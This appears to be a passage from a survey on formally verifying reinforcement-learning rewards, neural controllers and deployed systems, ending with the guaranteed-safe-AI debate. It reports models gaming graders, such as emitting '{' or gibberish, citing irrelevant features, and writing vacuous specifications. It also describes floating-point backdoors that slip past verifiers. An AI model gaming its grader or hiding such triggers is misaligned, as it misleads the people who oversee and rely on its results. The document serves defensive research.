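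A reward machine and the system together form an ordinary transition system, so bounded checks and induction apply directly. A finite machine cannot count without limit, so *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends the idea to machines with counters. Both kinds of machine rely on a labelling function to detect which events have just happened. If a robot covers its camera, the labels are wrong, and even a correctly verified machine gives reward for events that never occurred.

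Engineers can also write the task in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express that something must hold always or eventually. Software translates the formula into an automaton and rewards the agent for reaching accepting states. Jothimurugan proves that no translation of LTL into discounted rewards preserves the best policy in every system. Suppose reaching a goal earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A route that always arrives after 20 steps is worth 0.12, while a route that arrives after one step half the time and otherwise never arrives is worth 0.45. The agent prefers the risky route, although the specification requires only that it reach the goal, however long that takes. A γ closer to 1 solves this case but not one with a much longer safe route.

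He also proves that no algorithm can guarantee a policy that is probably close to the best after a predictable number of trials, even for simple safety and reachability specifications. One difficulty is that a risk too small to show up in the trials can become near certain in an endless run. Some algorithms offer guarantees if they are given information such as the smallest non-zero transition probability.

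Rewarding the agent only on acceptance makes learning slow, so *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also rewards progress through the automaton. The reward is the reduction in distance to acceptance, but the agent receives it only if the automaton can never return to the state it has just left. This condition prevents the exploit that the cleaning robot used. The agent can be rewarded at most once for leaving each state, and there are finitely many states, so the total has an upper limit.

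### Refining a specification with AutoSpec

A correct specification may still give the agent too little guidance. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2026) present AutoSpec, which adds detail to such specifications. It works with SpectRL, a language for describing tasks as combinations of instructions to reach one region while staying inside another. AutoSpec represents the task as a graph of these steps. When the agent performs a step badly, AutoSpec uses recorded runs to narrow a region, add a waypoint or find another route. The researchers tested each type of change on a navigation task designed to require it.

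| Problem | Refinement | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal region includes a blocked room | Remove the part no run reached | 15% | 85% |
| Shortest path uses a dangerous passage | Enlarge the area to avoid | 30% | 75% |
| Route is too long to learn at once | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Goal is unreachable from some starting states | Narrow the starting region | 40% | 80% |

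The last improvement partly reflects an easier task, because the refined version leaves out difficult starting states.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined specification also satisfies the original one, so the agent can't succeed by solving a different task. But if the original specification doesn't forbid covering the camera, the refined one may also allow it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a useful refinement exists or that the agent will learn it. On randomly generated maps with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to 60%. When the learning algorithm spread its exploration too thinly, some steps never succeeded, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to learn from and could not help.

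### Rewards from verified monitors

A proof about a control envelope can also supply part of a reward. A ModelPlex monitor is a formula that checks whether an action lies within a proved envelope. In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch turn the monitor's yes-or-no answer into a number. A condition such as v ≤ 50 becomes the margin 50 − v. They take the smallest margin for conditions joined by "and", and the largest for those joined by "or". They prove that the action satisfies the monitor if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

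The agent receives its usual reward while it satisfies the monitor. When it violates the monitor, it also receives the negative margin as a penalty. Qian and Mitsch ignore positive margins because rewarding them could make the agent overly cautious.

They also suggest subtracting a fixed amount for each violation, large enough to outweigh the usual reward. If that reward lies between −1 and 0 per step, subtracting 1 ensures that no violating step scores higher than a compliant one. A whole run that includes a violation can still score higher than a compliant run. Suppose a careful driver loses 0.3 on each of ten steps, for a total of −3. Another driver who speeds once, scoring just under −1 on that step, and loses nothing on the others scores higher overall.

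They also suggest cubing negative margins to strengthen penalties. A margin of −2 becomes −8, but −0.5 becomes −0.125, so small violations receive weaker penalties than before. Checking an assertion that scaling never weakens a penalty would reveal this immediately.

Qian and Mitsch trained agents to drive a simulated car through zones with different speed limits, using a monitor derived from a model adapted from train protection. Training with a penalty from the monitor converged after 1,250 rounds, compared with 3,000 for a hand-written reward, although the learning rates also differed. Some of these agents kept to the limits, but others broke them when the next limit was lower.

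In another test, the researchers deliberately set the monitor to require each speed limit only by the end of its zone. When they also emphasised speed in the reward, the agent drove accordingly and then entered the 40 km/h zone too fast to satisfy even this monitor. The proof covers the model but not how an engineer connects its variables to the simulator, so a mistake in that connection can teach the agent the wrong behaviour.

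### Learned reward models

Language-model developers often train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with each pair labeled to show which response people preferred. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines one possible fault, in which a change that preserves the meaning of the text reverses the model's preference. To prove that a reward model doesn't have this fault, a verifier would need a formula for "has the same meaning", and nobody has one.

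The engineer can check a narrower property by running every version of one response through the model. If the response has ten replaceable words with three options each, there are 59,049 versions, which a computer can check exhaustively. This needs no solver and works for a model of any size, but it covers only that response and those replacements. For a small reward network with a few numerical inputs, such as a robot's position and speed, a neural-network verifier can check bounds, monotonicity and stability over the whole input range. As with controllers, the limit is about a few hundred units, whereas reward models for language models commonly have a billion parameters or more.

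One certificate does exist at that scale, but it is narrow. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates how much a reward model can change before it reverses its judgement of whether a response is better or worse than the average of its group. The calculation covers changes only to the last layer, which is linear. If w is the vector of that layer's weights and u is the difference between the response's internal representation and the group average, the response's advantage is w·u. Changing w by a vector δ changes the advantage by at most ‖δ‖·‖u‖, so its sign is safe as long as

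‖δ‖ < |w·u| / ‖u‖

The experiments used a model with a billion parameters and relied on sampling to test wider changes, such as noise in all its weights. Even within its radius, the certificate doesn't show that the original judgement was right.

*VeriBound* (2026) derives statistical bounds for models trained on labels from formal tools to score individual reasoning steps. These bounds limit the expected error on new data similar to the training data, so they do not cover the unusual text an agent may produce while seeking reward. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for a reward model's failures and trains on them, but does not claim to make the model robust to every paraphrase. No research from 2025 or 2026 appears to formally verify a complete language-model reward model or a grader used to train one.

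### Graders for language models

Formal tools also serve as graders. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the proof assistant Lean checks each step of a proof as well as the whole, and the model earns rewards for both. But *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that a model can learn to pass a checker without solving the intended problem.

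A model that writes specifications can get approval by writing one that is always true. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that such a specification could score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails verification, so its grader gives zero for vacuous specifications, added assumptions and changes to the program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives partial credit to programs that compile but fail verification, and warns that a rising score may not mean that the model has become better at the original task.

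Learned graders can accept meaningless answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model learned to get reward from a grader of mathematical answers by writing a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. After about 450 rounds, the training reward diverged from the score a stronger model assigned.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studies this problem in a setting small enough to compute the true reward. A program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, which can combine in 124,416 ways. A language model explains each decision by citing the features responsible. The researchers can compute every minimal set of features that settles the decision, so they can score the citations exactly.

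They then trained the model with flawed graders. One checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing all ten features is always sufficient, so this grader cannot penalise irrelevant ones. After training, this grader's average score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation, the model cited eight features when three were sufficient. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

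Arunkumar and colleagues had already exposed the weakness before training by testing each grader on pairs of explanations with known true scores. The sufficiency grader ranked the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time. A grader that checked only the decision did no better than chance. In repeated experiments with other models and settings, the sufficiency grader always lowered the true score compared with exact training, though by varying amounts.

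This test used a sample of 60 situations. Ten features allow only 1,024 sets of citations per situation, so a program could compare the two scores on all 127 million combinations. For graders of open-ended work, nobody can compute the true score, so developers look for ways to cheat the grader and fix the ones they find. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a loop in which one model tries to cheat the grader, another patches it, and a solver confirms that honest solutions still pass. Even when the loop finds no more attacks, it hasn't proved that the grader resists attacks the loop never tried.

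### From a verified reward to a safe policy

Proving a property of the reward is a different task from proving a property of the trained policy. The repaired cleaning robot can't earn more than d, but it may still knock over a vase, because the reward has no term for vases. Even if the reward penalises every danger, training may not find the best policy. Some of Qian and Mitsch's agents broke speed limits despite the penalty, and about 40% of attempts on AutoSpec's random maps still failed.

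A verified reward can at least limit how often a policy breaks a rule. Suppose the engineer has proved that no run scores more than M and that no run that breaks the rule scores more than m, where m is below M. If the policy breaks the rule with probability p, its average score J is at most (1 − p)M + pm, so

p ≤ (M − J) / (M − m)

Suppose the cleaning robot starts with ten items and loses all its earnings if it enters the nursery. Then M = 10 and m = 0, and an average score of 9.5 means that it enters the nursery in at most 5% of runs. If a larger penalty means those runs score at most −990, the same average means that they make up at most 0.05% of runs.

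But J is the true average, which the engineer can only estimate from trials. If the robot entered the nursery in one run out of 2,000, the penalty would lower the true average by about half a point, yet a set of 1,000 trials would include no such run about 61% of the time. The estimate would then be too high and the calculated limit too low. The limit also applies only to the conditions under which the robot was tested.

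To guarantee that the policy never breaks the rule, the engineer has to verify the trained network or put a filter behind it. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Reinforcement Learning*, Mitsch proposes using the same proved monitor for the reward, the verifier's query and the filter. Training then teaches the network to stay inside the envelope, and the verifier finds the regions where it doesn't. The filter covers those regions, and should need to intervene less often than it would with a network trained without the monitor.

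## From the verified model to the deployed system

Suppose the engineer has proved that network B keeps the tank at or below 10 and now connects it to a real valve. The proof applies to the real tank only if everything it relies on is correct, which engineers call the trusted base. For the tank this consists of:

- the specification and the harness
- the network file and the software that runs it
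- the arithmetic in which the controller computes
- the verifier and the theorem prover
- the model of the environment, with its inflow of one unit per step, exact sensor and valve that releases what the controller requests

Errors in the specification or the harness usually let a check pass, as most of the faulty open-source harnesses did. The other parts can fail even if the specification is right.

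### From the trained program to the verified file

Engineers usually train a network in one program and export it to a file for the verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) explains how the file can differ from the program. A common export method runs the program once on an example input and records the operations. If the program contains a branch, the file includes only the side that the run took.

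For example, the tank's program might use the network up to level 9 and a hand-written rule above that. An export recorded at level 5 would contain only the network. The verifier would then check the network at levels above 9, where the program never uses it, and nobody would check the rule.

Other differences are harder to spot because the program still runs and its output looks plausible. Examples include a different convention for handling image borders, or a vector of constants added along the wrong axis of a matrix. To find such errors, the engineer can run the original program and the exported file on the same inputs, including some on each side of every branch, and compare the results.

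### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, so the computer rounds after each operation. For instance, the 32-bit format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. The calculation 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0 with 32 bits and 1 with 64 bits, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 with both.

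Rounding errors are usually tiny, and a proof with some margin can absorb them. Network B always releases at least half a unit more than its proof requires, so ordinary rounding could not make it unsafe.

An attacker can make the error as large as they like. Suppose someone adds a term to network B:

N(x) = 0.5·max(0, x − 7) − 20·max(0, 1 − d), where d = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the new term is zero and the safety proof is still valid. A 32-bit controller that adds from left to right computes d as 0 and pumps 20 units into the tank on the first step.

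Rounding can undermine verified results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used numerical errors to refute claims that networks were robust. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. The attacks in the 2025 paper can also exploit the order of operations, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

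They added backdoors triggered by sums like d to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Two versions respond to precision, one to 32 bits and the other to 64. Three more, Order1 to Order3, respond to the order of addition. The network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly when a backdoor is inactive, but only 0.11% when it is active.

The team ran the order-based versions in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (two options), hardware (processor or graphics card), and batch size (one or ten images). They also tested eight verifiers on the networks, some in several configurations. A verifier counted as detecting a backdoor if it failed to certify any of the first 100 test images as robust.

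| Backdoor | Environments where it was active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With Order1, raising the batch size from one image to ten turned the backdoor off on the same graphics card with the same library. An engineer who tested the network in large batches would have seen normal accuracy, while a user who submitted single images would have got almost only wrong answers. Order3 never became active in these tests, but some orders of addition would trigger it. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order2 to luck, because they prove that these verifiers' methods cannot guarantee to cover every order.

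The experiment shows what an attacker can do but does not measure how often rounding harms an ordinary network. If the engineer trained the network and controls the file, a margin in the specification may be enough. If the network comes from someone else, the engineer needs a deployment environment with a fixed precision and order of operations, and a verifier that computes its bounds in the same way. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is reliable under these conditions, but do not offer a verifier for environments where the order varies.

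### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and contain bugs. In the main track of the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 answers from SobolBox that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, had five, CORA had two, and the other four tools had none.

Rounding affects even this count, because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, five of the seven tools received credit for fewer proofs. SobolBox's total fell from 1,122 to 740, presumably because the newly accepted counterexamples contradicted its answers.

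A false UNSAT answer is more dangerous than a false counterexample, because nobody notices it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Two of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe address this problem. SAT ReLU turns 100 random logical formulas into networks, half from satisfiable formulas and half from unsatisfiable ones, so the organisers know every answer in advance. SoundnessBench includes networks with planted counterexamples that the usual search methods rarely find. A tool that returns UNSAT for one of these networks has a bug. ACT, a 2026 entrant, also looks for bugs by running the network on sample inputs and checking that its internal values stay within the computed bounds.

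Such tests find some bugs, but a tool that passes them may still be wrong about the engineer's network. Running two verifiers reduces the risk further, though less if they share a method or a library. Checking each answer is better still.

### A certificate for an UNSAT answer

For an UNSAT answer, the verifier can supply a certificate, from which a much simpler program can confirm that no counterexample exists.

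These certificates rely on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a set of inequalities of the form "… ≥ 0" has no solution, we can always multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them so that the variables cancel and a false statement remains, such as −2 ≥ 0. The set can also include equations, whose multipliers may be positive or negative.

For example, a level x between 0 and 10 with N(x) < x − 9 would violate Network B's lemma. The certificate below also rules out equality. It splits the query at level 7, where the network's only unit changes from zero to non-zero.

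Up to level 7 the outflow is 0, so a violation would need x − 9 ≥ 0. The case itself requires 7 − x ≥ 0. Adding the two gives

(x − 9) + (7 − x) = −2 ≥ 0

which is false. Above level 7 the outflow is 0.5·(x − 7), so a violation would need x − 9 − 0.5·(x − 7) ≥ 0, which simplifies to 0.5x − 5.5 ≥ 0. Adding half of 10 − x ≥ 0 gives

(0.5x − 5.5) + 0.5·(10 − x) = −0.5 ≥ 0

which is also false. The certificate consists of the split at 7 and the multipliers, which are 1 and 1 in the first case and 1 and 0.5 in the second. Finding the right splits and multipliers for a large network can take hours, but checking them needs only multiplication and addition.

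### The Marabou checker in Imandra

The verifier Marabou can produce such certificates and comes with a checker, but this checker uses floating-point arithmetic, and nobody has proved its code correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative that computes with exact numbers. The new checker is written in Imandra, a theorem prover in which one can both run programs and prove theorems about them.

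They also proved that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. The proof uses induction over the tree of case splits. Farkas' lemma covers each final case, and a split never loses a solution because any solution to the original query must satisfy one of the two new queries.

The team tested the checker on 276 queries about a vehicle collision prediction network with 137 ReLU units and 180 queries about a robot controller with 32 ReLU units. They left out certificates of 5 MB or more and switched off some of Marabou's optimisations, whose steps Farkas' lemma does not directly justify. The checker accepted every remaining certificate. The table gives average times in seconds.

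| Task | Marabou's search | Original checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot controller | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Checking in Imandra takes almost five times as long as finding the answer. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that its simple data structures, such as lists, account for part of the delay. Half a minute per query is a short wait for a controller that the engineer verifies once before deployment, but it would be harder to accept for a large network that needs thousands of queries after each change.

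With this checker, a bug in Marabou's search can no longer lead to a false proof. The engineer still has to trust Imandra and that the query matches the deployed network. The theorem is about exact arithmetic, so a valid certificate could also exist for the version of network B that floods the tank on 32-bit hardware.

### What TorchLean checks and assumes

TorchLean, a framework for the theorem prover Lean, is an attempt to close several of these gaps at once. The user defines a network in Lean, and TorchLean uses this one definition to run the network, train it and compute bounds. The same definition can work with exact numbers, intervals or a detailed model of 32-bit arithmetic. Lean also rejects a network whose layers do not fit together.

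TorchLean's *Verification* documentation distinguishes results that Lean has proved, results from other programs that Lean has checked, and assumptions. For example, Lean has proved that one fast method for a common language-model operation gives the same result as the standard definition. Engineers still assume that the code on the graphics card follows this method correctly, and they support that assumption by testing.

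Results from the verifier α,β-CROWN fall between these categories. The verifier splits the input region into boxes and computes a lower bound for each. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, Lean checks that every box lies inside the region and that the bounds marked as good enough exceed their thresholds. Lean does not check how α,β-CROWN calculated the bounds, so a wrong bound would pass. The documented conditions also do not require the boxes to cover the whole region, so a file with a box missing could pass. For another kind of certificate, TorchLean has a stricter check in which Lean recalculates the bounds at each unit.

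Doing more inside Lean can limit what is proved and slow computation. On 30 queries about networks for handwritten digits, the methods that run in Lean proved at most six, while an external program found bounds good enough for 13. George and colleagues treat the external results only as candidates until Lean has checked them. In another test, the last training stage of a small controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds (20 minutes) with the detailed model of 32-bit arithmetic. The detailed model is therefore useful for checking a finished controller but impractical for training a large one.

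### A tank with more inflow

The proofs and certificates so far assume that the model of the tank is right. Network B is safe for any inflow up to 1.5 units per step. Suppose a new pump raises the inflow to 1.6. Starting from level 1, the tank then goes through these levels:

2.6, 4.2, 5.8, 7.4, 8.8, 9.5, 9.85, 10.025

At step 8 the level passes the limit, and it keeps rising towards 10.2. The proof for an inflow of one unit is still valid, but it no longer applies to this tank. A filter that assumed the same inflow would not help, because at level 9.9 it would accept an outflow of 0.9, and the next level would be 10.6.

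The engineer can watch for such changes with a run-time monitor, which compares measurements with the assumptions of the proof. For the tank, the monitor can calculate the inflow after every step:

inflow = new level − old level + outflow

With the new pump, the level rises from 1 to 2.6 on the first step while the valve is shut, so the monitor detects an inflow of 1.6 units seven steps before the tank exceeds its limit. It then has to trigger a response that works under the new conditions, such as switching off the pump. The filter's fallback of releasing one unit per step would still let the level rise by 0.6 units per step.

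Real measurements are less exact. If each reading of the level can be off by 0.05, the calculated inflow can be off by 0.1. To catch every inflow above 1.5, the monitor has to raise the alarm when the calculated inflow reaches 1.4, and it will sometimes do so when the true inflow is only slightly above 1.3.

This monitor cannot detect some errors. If the sensor always reads two units too low, the error cancels when the monitor subtracts one level from the other. The calculated inflow is correct, but the network opens the valve too late, and the level passes 10 even with an inflow of one unit. A second sensor would reveal the problem. The engineer therefore has to determine, for each assumption, which measurement would show that it has failed.

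### Combining proofs with tests

For many environments, nobody can write an equation as simple as the tank's. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs for some parts of a system with tests for others. Each component gets a contract with an assumption about its inputs and surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour when the assumption holds. The evidence for a contract can be a proof in Lean, a set of simulations or an outside claim, such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool combines the contracts, calculates how likely the overall guarantee is to hold, and records which evidence supports it.

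Their main example is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser, and a camera with a neural network. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if that car is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy in clear air. The camera has no such guarantee. The system uses the median of the three measurements.

If the car in front is wide enough and the air is clear, the radar and the laser are both accurate. The median of the radar, laser and network readings always lies between the radar and laser readings, so it is accurate too, whatever the network outputs. This proof covers the distance measurement in those conditions without simulation, so all the tests can focus on fog, rain and narrow vehicles.

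For example, suppose the proved conditions make up 60% of driving and the engineer can run 3,000 simulations. If the simulations cover all conditions and none fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If they cover only the unproved 40% and none fails, the same bound applies to that part alone, so the bound on the overall failure rate is about 0.04%. Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees for both the braking system and a drone than testing the whole system gives with the same amount of computing.

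These guarantees cover runs of finite length and depend on the simulator and the mix of conditions it generates. If fog is more common on real roads than in the simulations, the true failure rate may be higher. The manufacturers' claims also become part of the trusted base. Monitors can supplement this approach, and Vin and colleagues allow them as components of the system under test.

### After retraining or quantisation

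Networks often change after verification, and even a small change can invalidate a proof. Engineers retrain them on new data or quantise them, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time.

Suppose quantisation changes network B's weight from 0.5 to 0.49. With an inflow of 1.5 units, the original network keeps the level below 10, but the quantised one lets a tank that starts at level 1 pass 10 on the tenth step. With an inflow of 1 unit, both versions are safe. The engineer can't tell from the size of the change which proofs still hold, so has to run the verifier again on the file that will be deployed.

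Dividing the system into components limits how much verification the engineer must repeat when a network changes. For the tank, the engineer repeats only the two queries about the network. In the braking system, the proof for clear air still holds with a new camera network because it does not rely on the camera, but the engineer would have to repeat the tests for the remaining conditions.

Vehicle uses a hash of the network file to detect retraining, and the same hash also detects quantisation. It does not detect a new graphics card, a different batch size or an update to the software library, although each can change the order of operations. The engineer should therefore record the environment along with the file and treat a change in either as a reason to check again.

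### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to far more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such a system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. In the tank example, the world model is the equation for the next level and the specification is the limit of 10.

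In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but only estimates about the physical world. The tank with the new pump is a small example of this gap. Dickson is mainly concerned with much larger dangers, such as attacks with engineered pathogens. He argues that nobody can model the relevant biology and human behaviour in enough detail or measure the starting conditions precisely enough, and that advances in AI are unlikely to remove these obstacles in time.

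Dalrymple and colleagues make every guarantee relative to a world model, so the two sides agree that a proof is only as good as its model. They disagree about whether good enough models can be built. Defenders of the programme can reply that a model that includes everything that could happen does not have to predict what will happen. Network B's proof, for example, covers every inflow between 0 and 1.5 without predicting which will occur. Monitors can also detect when real conditions fall outside the range the model covers.

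This reply works for systems like the tank, where a proof is still possible with a generous range, but it works less well for Dickson's examples. A model that allowed every possible effect of a new molecule on the human body would include fatal ones, so no proof of safety could succeed. A monitor would also help little if the first measurable sign of a failed assumption were an outbreak.

A more promising defence is to choose narrower tasks. Tested models of power grids, aircraft and industrial plants already exist, and engineers could put a verified filter between an AI system and the equipment it controls. Specifications about software also avoid much of Dickson's objection. For instance, a proof that a program never writes outside its own memory needs a model of the computer but not of biology or society. Neither defence helps with a general assistant that advises millions of people, because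 nobody has a formula for harmful advice or a model of what people will do with the advice they get.

By 2026 the programme had working tools for parts of the task. The Imandra checker has certified results for networks with up to 137 units, ScenicProver can combine proofs with tests for a simplified braking system, and language models can write some of the proofs. ARIA, a British research funding agency, supports work in this area under the name Safeguarded AI, and one of its grants supported a co-author of the Imandra checker. No published proof appears to cover the behaviour of a general-purpose AI system in the physical world. Faster verifiers and better proof-writing models would not by themselves change this, because the world model and specification would still be missing.
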